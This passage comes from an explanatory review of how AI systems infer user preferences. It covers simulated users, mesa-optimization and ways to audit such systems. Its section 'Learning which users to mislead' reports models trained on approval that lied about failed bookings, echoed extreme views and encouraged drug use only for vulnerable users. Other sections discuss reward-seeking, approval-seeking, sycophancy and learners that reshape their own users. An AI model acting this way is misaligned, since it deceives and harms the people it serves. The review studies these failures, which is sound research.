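The Bayesian Assistant's guesses taught the model more than the right answers did because the right answer in the first round depends on preferences that the assistant has no way of knowing. A model that imitates an all-knowing assistant therefore sees recommendations that the evidence can't justify. The Bayesian Assistant's guess, by contrast, is what somebody should conclude from the evidence so far. To check whether mistakes in the training data were enough to explain the benefit, the researchers replaced 40% of the right answers with random wrong ones, and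 the resulting model reached only 45%. The Bayesian Assistant's starting assumptions mattered less. Even when it began by assuming the opposite of Gemma's own expectations about travellers, its guesses trained Gemma to 66%.

The transfer to hotels and shopping is evidence of a general skill, and the trained models also handled flights described by two to eight features. But these tests don't show how the models would do with people, because the hotel guests were simulated with the same kind of weighted sum as the travellers, and the shoppers were programs with randomly chosen goals, such as buying a machine-washable shirt.

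Qiu and colleagues recruited 500 participants. Each rated how much they cared about departure time, duration, stops and price, and then chose one flight from each of five sets of three. The researchers told them to follow their stated preferences and required them to think for at least 30 seconds before each choice. Even so, their choices matched their stated preferences only 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices.

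Qiu and colleagues blame this mismatch for the drop in every trained assistant's accuracy with people. All the models did better on participants whose choices matched their ratings in at least four of the five rounds, about 40% of the data. Some of that improvement is automatic, because this selects people who behave like the simulated travellers. A mismatch also doesn't have to be the participant's mistake. Someone who wants a cheap flight unless it takes more than ten hours can't express this with one rating per feature. The 60% therefore measures both how inconsistent people are and how badly a weighted sum describes them.

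Untrained Gemma did surprisingly well with people from the start, though it didn't improve with more examples of their choices. Most participants wanted cheap flights, so a model that favours cheap flights by default can often predict correctly without learning anything about the individual. Much of Gemma's apparent failure had come from the artificial population, in which preferences were evenly balanced. When the researchers replaced it with simulated travellers based on the preferences real participants had stated, untrained Gemma scored around 60% instead of 37%.

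This makes the benefit of training look smaller. With human users, the models trained on Bayesian guesses consistently beat those trained on right answers, but they beat the untrained models only in some model families. Training had taught the models to learn from users' choices, but it had probably also weakened a useful expectation about what most people want. Training on simulated users with a realistic mix of preferences might have taught the same skill without weakening that expectation.

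The trained models beat the exact Bayesian Assistant with real people, although they had learned by imitating it. The Bayesian Assistant gives a set of weights zero probability as soon as one choice contradicts it. If each choice independently had a 60% chance of matching a person's stated preferences, only 0.6⁴, or 13%, of people would match them four times in a row. By the fifth round, the Bayesian Assistant would have ruled out the stated preferences of the other 87%. The trained models learned a less rigid version of the rule. When the researchers made simulated travellers choose against their own preferences between 10% and 60% of the time, trained Gemma was more accurate than the Bayesian Assistant.

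This is a practical advantage, but it doesn't show that a learned approximation is better than Bayesian inference. The exact program assumed that people choose without error, which was wrong for these people. A version that allowed for mistakes would be a fairer comparison and would take only a few extra lines of code.

The researchers also scored the assistants on the choices implied by each participant's stated preferences, instead of the choices the participant made. Trained Gemma did best on this measure, while untrained Gemma started well and got worse as it saw more choices. So the trained model had inferred something about people's stated preferences, even from choices that often departed from them.

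### Learning from simulated conversations

Flight choices are a narrow kind of evidence, and assistants usually learn about people from their writing. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how the simulated user affects an assistant trained by talking to it. Their assistants had to work out a user's goal over a conversation of up to five exchanges, rather than infer lasting preferences from past choices. Automatic judges that had access to the user's goal scored the result.

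All the assistants started from the same model, Qwen2.5 3B, and only the simulated user differed. The simplest simulator was a larger Qwen model given a goal and told to play a human user. Improved versions started with a real person's first message or added a persona, such as an impatient user. For the fitted simulator, the researchers trained the same Qwen model to reproduce users' messages from WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT models.

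In the human study, 283 people worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Each talked to two assistants side by side for at least five turns and chose the better response each time:

- The assistant trained with the simplest role-playing simulator beat the original assistant 50.6% of the time (95% interval 46.5 to 54.9), so training had no detectable benefit.
- The assistant trained with the fitted simulator beat the original 58.1% of the time (54.3 to 61.8).
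- The assistant trained with the fitted simulator beat the one trained with role-play 57.3% of the time (53.4 to 61.1).

The human study included only the simplest role-playing simulator, so the comparison may underrate role-play in general. On WildBench, a benchmark of difficult real requests, the assistant trained with the simplest simulator beat the original assistant 55.4% of the time, compared with 61.3% for the one trained with personas and 68.4% for the one trained with the fitted simulator. WildBench may favour the fitted simulator, since both draw on WildChat, though on separate conversations. The fitted simulator helped most in creative writing and role-playing. There was no significant difference in mathematics or coding, where success depends more on solving the problem than on understanding the user.

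Assistants improved as the fitted simulator grew, possibly because a larger model trained on real messages can capture more of how people write. A role-playing simulator built on a newer and larger model didn't produce a significantly better assistant. A more capable model may play a user more fluently without becoming more like one.

The researchers also tested each assistant with simulators it hadn't met in training. The table gives the judges' average scores out of 100.

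| Simulator used in the test | Original assistant | Trained with simplest role-play | Trained with personas | Trained with fitted simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-play with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fitted simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fitted simulator, from later conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

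Three very different assistants look equally good when tested with the simplest role-playing simulator. The fitted simulators separate them, and the differences grow as conversations get longer. Suh and colleagues conclude that testing against several simulators can serve as a practical substitute for human tests. This works for ranking the assistants, since the order agrees with the human study, but not for measuring how much they improved. Even with the fitted simulators, the assistant trained with the simplest role-play gained 12 points over the original, while people saw no improvement. Part of the gain may come from the assistant learning to score well with the automatic judges.

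### How simulated users differ from people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, directly measured the differences between real and simulated users. They used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customer-service requests for an airline and a shop. Simulated customers normally make the requests, but in this study 451 people did the same 165 tasks as 31 simulators. The researchers scored similarity to real customers out of 100, using six measures: how customers write, share information, ask for clarification and react to errors, how often the agent succeeds with them, and how they rate it. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator scored 76.0.

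The gap was widest in style. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15% were polite, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's. Simulated customers also tended to provide names, dates and order numbers up front, and they rarely complained. This made the agent's job easier, and it succeeded up to 77.8% of the time with simulators, compared with 63.6% with people. These rates apparently come from the benchmark's automatic check, which is unreliable, since people considered the task a success in 71% of the conversations it marked as failures.

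A value-inference procedure that trains on such simulated users will rarely encounter a terse or incomplete message. Better instructions may not solve this. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's prompt to reflect their findings, some of its behavior became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, studied whole populations of users because an average can hide that real people vary while simulated ones are all alike. They took 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, and had 24 simulators pursue the same goals. A language model described how each user behaved, and they sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters. They compared how real and simulated users were spread across the clusters using the Jensen–Shannon divergence,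 which is 0 when two distributions are identical.

Two groups of real users with similar goals diverged from each other by 0.028 on coding. The best simulator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, diverged from real users by 0.246, nearly nine times as much. Every simulator was further from real users on writing than on coding. Gemini reproduced some habits well, such as rejecting a proposed solution or asking for an alternative, but it rarely gave curt, businesslike instructions and often added greetings and enthusiastic thanks that real users left out. Part of the measured gap may come from the assistants, because the real users had been talking to older ChatGPT models and the simulated ones to a recent Qwen model. Even the same person might respond differently to the two.

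A simple classifier could tell real users' descriptions from simulated ones with an accuracy of 90.9% to 99.6%, depending on the simulator. With equal numbers of each, the accuracy also gives a lower limit on the total variation distance between the two populations:

TV ≥ 2 × accuracy − 1

So even for the simulator that was hardest to detect, the distance is at least about 0.82. The general bound for a shifted population would allow the average loss to rise by as much as 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes the bound practically useless. The actual loss could still be small if the differences are unrelated to what people want. For example, an unnecessary thank-you may be irrelevant to someone's taste in films.

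Testing on several simulators also provides less independent evidence than it seems, because many simulators behave alike. Mehri and colleagues found that 30% of the simulator pairs they compared had a divergence below 0.10, far closer than any simulator came to real people. Mixing simulators helped when they behaved differently. Drawing each conversation at random from either Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4 lowered the divergence from real people on coding to 0.226, a small improvement compared with the remaining gap.

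The two studies disagree about simulators trained to imitate people. One of these, HumanLM-opinion, was among the most realistic simulators on coding in Mehri and colleagues' study but scored only 46.9 in Zhou and colleagues' study. Zhou and colleagues suspect that such models have trouble following the detailed instructions of a customer-service task. A simulator that is realistic in one setting can evidently be a poor choice in another, so designers would need to compare it with real people in the setting where they plan to use it.

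*Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) gives evidence that such differences can make a learned predictor fail. The researchers trained models to rank answers to questions and measured them by rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Models trained on synthetic answers reached 0.947 on other synthetic answers but −0.073 on real answers from an online platform. Models trained on real answers worked on both kinds, reaching 0.759 on synthetic ones. The researchers ranked the real answers by user engagement, which is not the same as preference. When 100 people compared matched answers, they preferred directly generated AI answers to real ones 60% of the time, though they found the AI answer more human-like only 7% of the time. The predictor may therefore have failed partly because engagement differs from what people prefer when asked.

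Recording more than each person's choices may help. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), networks that learned only from synthetic two-way choices did well on familiar kinds of preference and much worse on unfamiliar ones. Adding the time each choice took improved the results, which makes sense because people often decide faster when they strongly prefer one option. The researchers also used real people's choices with recorded response times, which a website can collect without asking users anything extra.

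### Unusual people and changing preferences

*Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated and human users of AI agents and found that simulation obscures demographic disparities. The paper warns that an agent optimized for simulated users may fail most often for people whose communication style is underrepresented in the simulation. For instance, the simulated users' politeness and frequent questions may reflect norms that many groups don't share.

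The human studies give little reassurance on this point, because their participants were also a narrow group. All of Qiu and colleagues' participants used English as their primary language, and 56% were from the United States or the United Kingdom. Zhou and colleagues describe theirs as a single, mostly English-speaking US population. Singh and colleagues aimed for a spread of continents, but their 50 participants are too few to compare one continent with another. If ten came from one continent and gave 110 answers in total, the margin of error on their win rate would be about nine percentage points, even if the answers were independent.

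Qiu and colleagues' simulated travellers show how a procedure can fail people with unusual tastes. The researchers measured how far each traveller's weights were from a model's expectations before it received any choices. For untrained Gemma, accuracy after five rounds fell by about 10 percentage points for each unit of distance, on a scale that went up to about 2. After Gemma was trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses, distance no longer reduced accuracy. Training on a uniform population weakened Gemma's useful expectations about ordinary travellers, but it also made the model fairer to unusual ones. Training on realistic proportions instead would improve accuracy for the majority but might make the model less accurate again for people with unusual tastes, especially those who have supplied only one or two choices.

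Preferences also change, and neither of the personalization studies with new participants was long enough to test this. Singh and colleagues describe theirs as strictly non-longitudinal, and Qiu and colleagues' sessions averaged about six minutes. A procedure that assumes fixed preferences can be slow to detect a change. Suppose a traveller takes the cheapest flight ten times, then gets a better-paid job and always takes a faster one. Under the error rates assumed for thrifty and hurried travellers in the first section, the ten cheap flights put the odds that the traveller is thrifty at about 3.4 million to 1. Each fast flight divides those odds by 8, so it would take eight in a row before the procedure rated the traveller as more likely to be hurried. Designers could shorten this delay by including people whose tastes change in the training population, since networks can learn to follow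 a changing source when their training contains such changes. They would still have to decide how often and how suddenly the simulated people's tastes change, and the trained procedure would assume that real people's tastes change in the same way.

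## When the learned procedure has an objective of its own

Unlike a procedure that predicts choices from recorded menus, an assistant that recommends flights can change the people it learns from, because its recommendations affect what travellers see, choose and come to like. If its developers keep training it on travellers' reactions, they may reward behaviour that has little to do with working out what travellers want.

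### Base objectives and inner objectives

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argue in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that training can produce a system with a goal that nobody chose for it. They define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented within the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching.

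Gradient descent, the usual training method, is what Hubinger and colleagues call the base optimizer. It searches for parameters that do well on a base objective, such as the number of thumbs-up an assistant receives. The network it produces may only apply rules that worked in training, or it may run a search of its own, which would make it a mesa-optimizer. The standard by which it ranks its options is then its mesa-objective, or inner objective. This objective is a product of training, unlike the base objective, which programmers write.

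Training can test an inner objective only in the situations that arise during training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for reaching doors in a maze where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn the same reward there. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the second agent, which the paper calls pseudo-aligned, may go to the red objects instead. This is more dangerous than ordinary failure in an unfamiliar setting because the agent can still pursue the wrong objective skilfully.

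The inner loop of a meta-learned procedure is not necessarily a mesa-optimizer in this sense. In Meta Reward Modeling, for example, the designers wrote the inner loop and chose what it minimizes. FSPO leaves more room for an unplanned search, because nobody specifies how the model gets from a person's comparisons to an answer.

### An assistant trained on approval

The argument applies to a travel assistant in four steps:

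1. The developers want the assistant to find flights that suit each traveller. They can't measure this directly, so they reward it for thumbs-up.
2. In training, travellers usually approve of flights that suit them. An assistant can therefore score well by pursuing what travellers want, by pursuing approval, or by keeping travellers easy to predict, since predictable people are easier to please.
3. Gradient descent responds only to the score. Where these objectives lead to the same recommendations, it can't tell them apart.
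4. In use, the objectives come apart. A cheap itinerary with a very short connection may win approval on the day of booking, weeks before the traveller misses the second flight. An assistant that pursued the traveller's wants would mention the risk, while one that pursued approval might leave it out.

An approval-seeking assistant would be doing exactly what its training rewarded. Hubinger and colleagues call the gap between the base objective and the programmers' intentions the outer alignment problem, and the gap between the base objective and the inner objective the inner alignment problem. Pursuing approval is an outer failure here, while pursuing predictability would be both an outer and an inner failure. With simulated travellers, designers can instead reward the assistant for satisfying wants they already know. But if those travellers always approve when they get what they want, the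 assistant could still learn to pursue approval, which would be an inner failure.

If developers score the assistant on accuracy, having more predictable travellers can also raise its score directly. Suppose it predicts correctly 90% of the time for half its travellers and 60% of the time for the other half, an average of 75%. If poor service drives away unpredictable travellers until they make up a fifth of the total, the average rises to 84%, even though the assistant predicts no traveller better than before.

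### Wrong about the person, or right and aiming elsewhere

In an earlier example, an assistant's procedure mistook a traveller who disliked stops for one who wanted to save money. Another assistant might correctly infer the dislike of stops but offer the same cheap flight because low prices get quick approval. As long as the two assistants make the same recommendations and get the same ratings, training can't distinguish the mistaken one from the approval-seeking one.

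More evidence, a more varied training population or a better choice model would help the mistaken assistant. The same changes would make the approval-seeking assistant better at predicting what each traveller will approve, and so better at pursuing the wrong objective. To fix that, its developers would have to change the reward, for instance by collecting ratings after the trip, or limit the assistant's influence on travellers.

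*Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a system that was wrong about people. A small language model helped simulated shoppers and learned each night from the attempts it judged successful. Some shoppers who gave up thanked it warmly before leaving. In three of five runs, the model mistook one to three of these farewells for success on the first night. Scores in those runs fell to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered, and at least 96% of what the model learned in them came from failed attempts. The other two runs reached 55 and 57, close to the 62 reached with accurate information about outcomes. Since better information fixed the problem, we need not suppose that the model had a different aim in the failing runs.

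*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how much a system can change the preferences of the people it influences. It compares a person's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline policy, and caps both the shift at each step and the total shift. Somebody has to choose the baseline and measure the preferences. If the measurements come from the same value-inference procedure, its mistakes will distort the limit too.

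### Outer loops that reward changing the users

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether adding an outer loop could lead a system to change its own inputs. In the simplest test, a learner repeatedly predicted two random numbers, each with an average of zero. If the learner didn't try to influence the numbers, its best prediction was zero for both. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one number, the other stopped varying in the next round.

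Suppose both numbers have a variance of 1. Predicting zero every time gives an expected squared error of 1 + 1 = 2 per round. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the error on one number but removes the error on the other, for a total of about 1.25. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't find this strategy because it reduces only the current round's error, which always increases when the prediction moves away from zero.

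The outer loop was population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that has made its next target easier gets a better score, so the outer loop copies it. Learners in large populations often made their targets easier, while learners without an outer loop almost never did.

In another test, an agent played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earned half a point more in the current round, but constant cooperation averaged 0 per round and constant defection −0.5. The researchers set the learning algorithm to count only the current round's reward, so it should have defected. Agents with an outer loop often cooperated anyway. But Q-learning, a standard method run without meta-learning, also cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, so an outer loop isn't the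 only possible cause.

Their third experiment simulated a news service. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who saw articles they disliked became less likely to return. Over 20 trials, recommenders with an outer loop of 20 learners became accurate sooner than ordinary recommenders, but they also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. When the two kinds were equally accurate, those with the outer loop caused more change above 60% accuracy and less below it. The simulation guaranteed some change whatever the recommender did, so the experiment shows how much the outer loop added.

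Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's influence benefited the next. This worked almost completely in the two small tests but not in the news service.

The learner in the number-prediction test consisted of two adjustable numbers, which can't search for anything. The outer loop did all the searching, so a system can come to change its users without being a mesa-optimizer. Most of the procedures described earlier avoid this problem because their outer loops use recorded or simulated choices that predictions can't alter. The problem could return if a company tried several versions of an assistant on live users and kept the one with the best ratings, because that selection process is also an outer loop.

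### Learning which users to mislead

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama 3 8B, a safety-trained language model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down from simulated users. In each round, the model talked to users, another language model supplied their feedback, and the researchers updated the model to produce more of what users liked. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds:

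- When a booking tool failed, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of travelling.
- When users asked political questions, it learned to agree with even extreme views.
- When users in a therapy-like conversation wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, it learned to encourage them.

Few real people would reward a therapist for encouraging drug use. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a population in which only a small share of users did, and described these users as gullible or overdependent. Even when these users made up 2% of the population, the model learned to encourage their drug use while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still did so when the researchers no longer described them as gullible, so it could evidently identify them from other cues.

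This is a successful inference put to a harmful use. A mismatched-user test would count it as personalization. Collecting more data about each user would probably make the targeting more precise.

Ordinary tests can miss such behaviour. If 2% of users receive harmful advice, a random sample of 50 conversations has a 36% chance of including none of them. In the version with 2% susceptible users, the model scored no worse on standard tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity than it had before training.

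The remedies had mixed results. Safety examples improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, even when they made up to 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from training often helped. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to discourage users from booking instead.

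The experiment had no real users, and the researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble. It also doesn't show that the model had an inner objective, because the base objective was approval and a rule such as "encourage users who sound dependent" would be enough to produce the behaviour. When the researchers prompted the model to reason before answering, it usually justified harmful advice as good for the user. They caution that such reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

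### Evidence from newer models and real users

Real approval can conflict with people's interests, though apparently not often. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that might distort a user's beliefs, replace their value judgements, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases of the most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

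In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for any of these harms received more thumbs-up than average. Ratings were also above average when users showed signs of having adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they showed signs of having acted against their own values or judgement, probably because these signs often included regret. Approval therefore seems least reliable when people don't notice the harm. These are correlations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer.

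Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model of the kind used to train Claude favours such answers. For 360 prompts designed to invite them, they generated up to 32 answers each and selected the one the reward model scored highest. Selecting answers this way did not substantially raise or lower the rate of harmful ones.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested how information about the user affects models' responses. They wrote 3,298 messages from simulated people, each containing a claim that deserved correction or at least caution, and gave them to 14 models. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the sender raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The rate rose for every model, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody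 else made little difference, so the models were responding to the fit between the profile and the message.

The models also treated users differently before receiving any profile. They agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% from users who seemed open to it. The wording of the messages may explain part of this gap, which resembles the targeting that Williams and colleagues found but is much milder.

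Training can increase inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with automated judges that either emphasized or suppressed values such as supportiveness. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to emphasize these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained to suppress them. The researchers had picked 20 values likely to have this effect. When they used 20 random values instead, the differences went in both directions.

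Other work suggests that the form of the information affects sycophancy. In *Recalling Too Well* (2026), giving models extracted memories about a user instead of the chat history made sycophancy 2.38 times as common on science questions and 1.55 times as common on moral ones. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also found increases from memory profiles, but GPT 5.1 showed no increase from user context.

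None of these results identifies the cause. A model may agree with a user because its training rewarded approval, or because it mistakes a fact about the user for evidence that the user is right. How the information is stored has a large effect, which fits the second explanation at least as well as the first.

### Whether trained networks search for anything

The best evidence of optimization inside trained networks comes from networks that only predict. Building on *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained small transformers to predict the next item in artificial sequences. They concluded that the networks fit a small model to the sequence as they read it, by reducing

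L(Φ) = ½ Σ (next item − Φ × current item)²

with steps of the form Φ ← Φ − η∇L(Φ). Here Φ is a temporary quantity in the network's activity, and η is the step size.

For the sequence 1, 2, 4, with Φ starting at 0 and η set to 0.1, the first step moves Φ to 1, which predicts 4 as the next item. The second moves it to 1.5, which predicts 6. Further steps bring Φ closer to 2, the best fit, which predicts 8. The researchers proved that a single simplified transformer layer can carry out one such step. They also found that the first layer of the trained networks combined neighbouring items, as the proposed algorithm requires.

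Von Oswald and colleagues call this mesa-optimization. The inner objective is to reduce the prediction error on numbers the network has already received, which doesn't require any particular outcome in the world. If a procedure fitted a traveller's weights in this way, its objective would not depend on what the traveller does next. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* notes that the process is also compatible with the Bayesian account of learning from context.

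Even this limited claim doesn't hold everywhere. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that the trained network performs one step of gradient descent under a certain condition on the data, but that in general it does something else. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) considers the evidence overwhelming for simple supervised tasks and very limited for more complex ones.

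Stronger evidence for goal-directed search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analysed a network that had learned the game by trial and error. They found that particular channels in its memory store its future moves. The network extends possible paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and drops those that hit obstacles. The strongest remaining path then suppresses the others. Erasing the memory of 37 randomly chosen path channels cut the share of puzzles solved by 41 percentage points, compared with 10.5 for 37 other channels.

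The network's inner standard also differed from its reward. Training subtracted 0.1 points for every move, but the path channels didn't record path length. The network usually took short routes because they connected to the target sooner. The researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. They conclude that goal-directed mesa-optimizers exist, and describe this mismatch as benign.

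The game Sokoban demands planning, and the researchers chose a network that others already believed could plan. A conversational assistant may need only a large collection of habits. Taufeeque and colleagues say that fitting a regression in context isn't goal-directed behaviour, and that it remains unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimize a goal.

### Evidence that would separate the views

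*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* sets out several rival predictions: powerful systems will pursue reward, acquire habits tied to particular contexts, or have almost arbitrary long-term goals. Any of these could produce behaviour that scores well in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that needs no unnecessary reasoning. That simplicity is a reason to test for reward-seeking, but it may not be enough to identify a system's goal, just as simplicity wasn't enough to identify what people want in Armstrong and Mindermann's analysis.

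Developers can run experiments on a model that nobody could run on a person. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained models on artificial documents that changed the models' beliefs about what graders reward. These beliefs conflicted with what users or developers wanted, and the researchers measured which the models followed. The models' tendency to side with the grader rose during reinforcement learning. The average shift towards the grader was 33% in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 86% in a version the researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its rewards.

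Developers could make the travel assistant believe that graders reward cheap flights, then test it with travellers who say they hate stops. If it still estimated accurately what those travellers want but recommended cheaper flights than before, the problem would be its objective. If its recommendations were wrong both before and after the change, and stayed the same, a mistaken estimate would be more likely. This test shows what the assistant's behaviour depends on, but not whether it searches for ways to please the grader.

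Blocking a familiar route to approval without retraining the assistant would give better evidence of search. An assistant that relied on habits should lose approval, while one that searched might find a new route at once. The booking assistant that switched from lying to discouragement doesn't provide this evidence, because Williams and colleagues had trained it with the filter in place, so the new behaviour could have come from training rather than search.

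The most direct evidence would come from finding a plan inside the assistant, changing it, and checking whether the behaviour changes to match, as Taufeeque and colleagues did with a network that plays Sokoban. They knew what to look for because a plan in Sokoban is a path across a grid, whereas nobody knows in advance what a plan to win a traveller's approval would look like inside a language model.

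## How a value-inference procedure could be audited

An auditor who didn't build a value-inference procedure can test it by recruiting people who took no part in its training, giving the procedure some of their choices, and checking its predictions of the rest. If the developers also grant access to the model's internal activity, the auditor can look for the model's estimate of a person's values and check whether the model acts on it. Both tests are useful because a model can predict choices well from a wrong estimate or barely use a good one.

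### Scoring each person separately

Suppose an auditor recruits 300 travellers and collects 40 held-back choices from each, with three flights on every menu. An overall accuracy of 80% could mean that the assistant is right about 80% of the time for everyone, or that it is right 95% of the time for four travellers in five and 20% of the time for the rest, who would do better with random recommendations. The average over all 12,000 answers is the same in both cases, so the auditor has to score each person separately and look at the spread.

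Scoring one person reliably takes a fair number of held-back choices. If the assistant predicts a traveller's choices correctly 80% of the time and is tested on only ten, it has a 3% chance of getting five or fewer right. About ten of the 300 travellers would then look like failures by chance. With 40 choices, it would almost never get half or fewer right.

The auditor also needs a version of the system that receives nothing from the individual, such as a single reward model, to count how many people personalization made worse off. An audit should include two more controls from the study by Byrne and colleagues: the procedure before meta-training and the mismatched-user test. Auditors also need people whom the developers never used to choose between versions, because in that study the versions' ranking on validation users was only loosely related to their ranking on test users, with a correlation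 of 0.47 that was not statistically significant. Testing with several simulators can help rank versions beforehand, as Suh and colleagues found, but the final scores have to come from people.

A procedure that beats the version without adaptation for nearly everyone has learned something useful about how individuals choose. It may still be wrong about what they want, since people can repeatedly make the same choice either because they want the outcome or by mistake.

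### How many people to recruit

The auditor has to decide in advance what counts as failing a person, for example predicting that person's choices less accurately than the no-adaptation version does. If a procedure fails a share p of the public, the chance that n randomly chosen people include no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible:

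(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an auditor tests 300 people and finds no failures, the failure rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. A single failure raises that limit to about 1.6%, and the auditor would need to test about 470 people in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1%. Requiring no failures among 300 people would often reject good procedures. A procedure that fails on 0.5% of people meets a 1% standard, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 people without a failure.

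This limit applies to the public as a whole. Suppose that 2% of travellers refuse to fly on a holy day. A random sample of 300 would include about six of them, and even if the procedure failed on none of the six, its failure rate for that group could plausibly be as high as 39%. A random sample would need about 15,000 people to include 300 of them, so auditors have to recruit by group. Ten groups of 300 would take 3,000 people. If the auditor wants to be 95% confident that all ten limits hold, each group needs about 530 people, because a bad procedure is more likely to pass at least one test by chance when there are ten.

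Auditors can recruit only the groups they can name and find. Age and religion are fairly easy to screen for. A questionnaire about what people consider when they make decisions could help find some people who care about things the training population ignored.

### Confidence, questions and abstention

A wrong estimate does less harm when it comes with an accurate measure of its uncertainty. If a procedure is calibrated, the predictions it assigns a probability of 80% come true 80% of the time, and the same holds for other probabilities. The procedure would fail a calibration check on the traveller who disliked stops, because it assigned a probability of 90% to the cheap flight and the traveller took it only 70% of the time.

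A calibration check that pools all users can miss differences between groups. If a procedure always reports 80% confidence, and is right every time for half its users and 60% of the time for the others, it looks perfectly calibrated overall. The auditor should therefore check each recruited group separately, and do so after one, three and ten choices, since a procedure may be well calibrated for people with many recorded choices but overconfident about newcomers. Calibration alone is a low standard, because a procedure could meet it by ignoring the individual and reporting how often the public takes each kind of flight.

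Tsvilodub and colleagues report figures that can be used to compare confidence with accuracy for two of the flight assistants that Qiu and colleagues trained. The assistant that learned from the Bayesian Assistant's guesses gave its chosen flight an average probability of 74%, close to its 76% accuracy in Qiu and colleagues' tests. The assistant that learned from the right answers gave its choice an average of 72% but was right only 61% of the time. The comparison is approximate because the two studies may have used different menus.

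Conformal prediction, a statistical method for attaching guarantees to any model's predictions, offers a way to decide when an assistant should ask:

1. Recruit 99 people and give the procedure some choices from each.
2. Have it predict one held-back choice per person, and record the probability it gave to the flight that the person took.
3. Find the cutoff that 90 of these 99 probabilities reach.
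4. For a new person, list every flight whose probability reaches the cutoff.

The list has at least a 90% chance of containing the new person's choice. Suppose the cutoff is 0.15 and the assistant gives three flights probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. The first two make the list, so the assistant should ask a question that separates them. If only one flight had made the list, the assistant could have recommended it without asking.

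*From predictions to confidence intervals* (2025) notes that the guarantee holds for any model and any number of calibration examples, provided that the data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, but the lists it produces are long. Here, the new person must be like one more draw from the population that supplied the 99, so calibrating on simulated people would break the condition. *Calibrating Wireless AI via Meta-Learned Context-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) proposes a correction for calibration data from a different setting. It reweights the data using a meta-learned estimate of the difference between the settings, so coverage depends on how good that estimate is.

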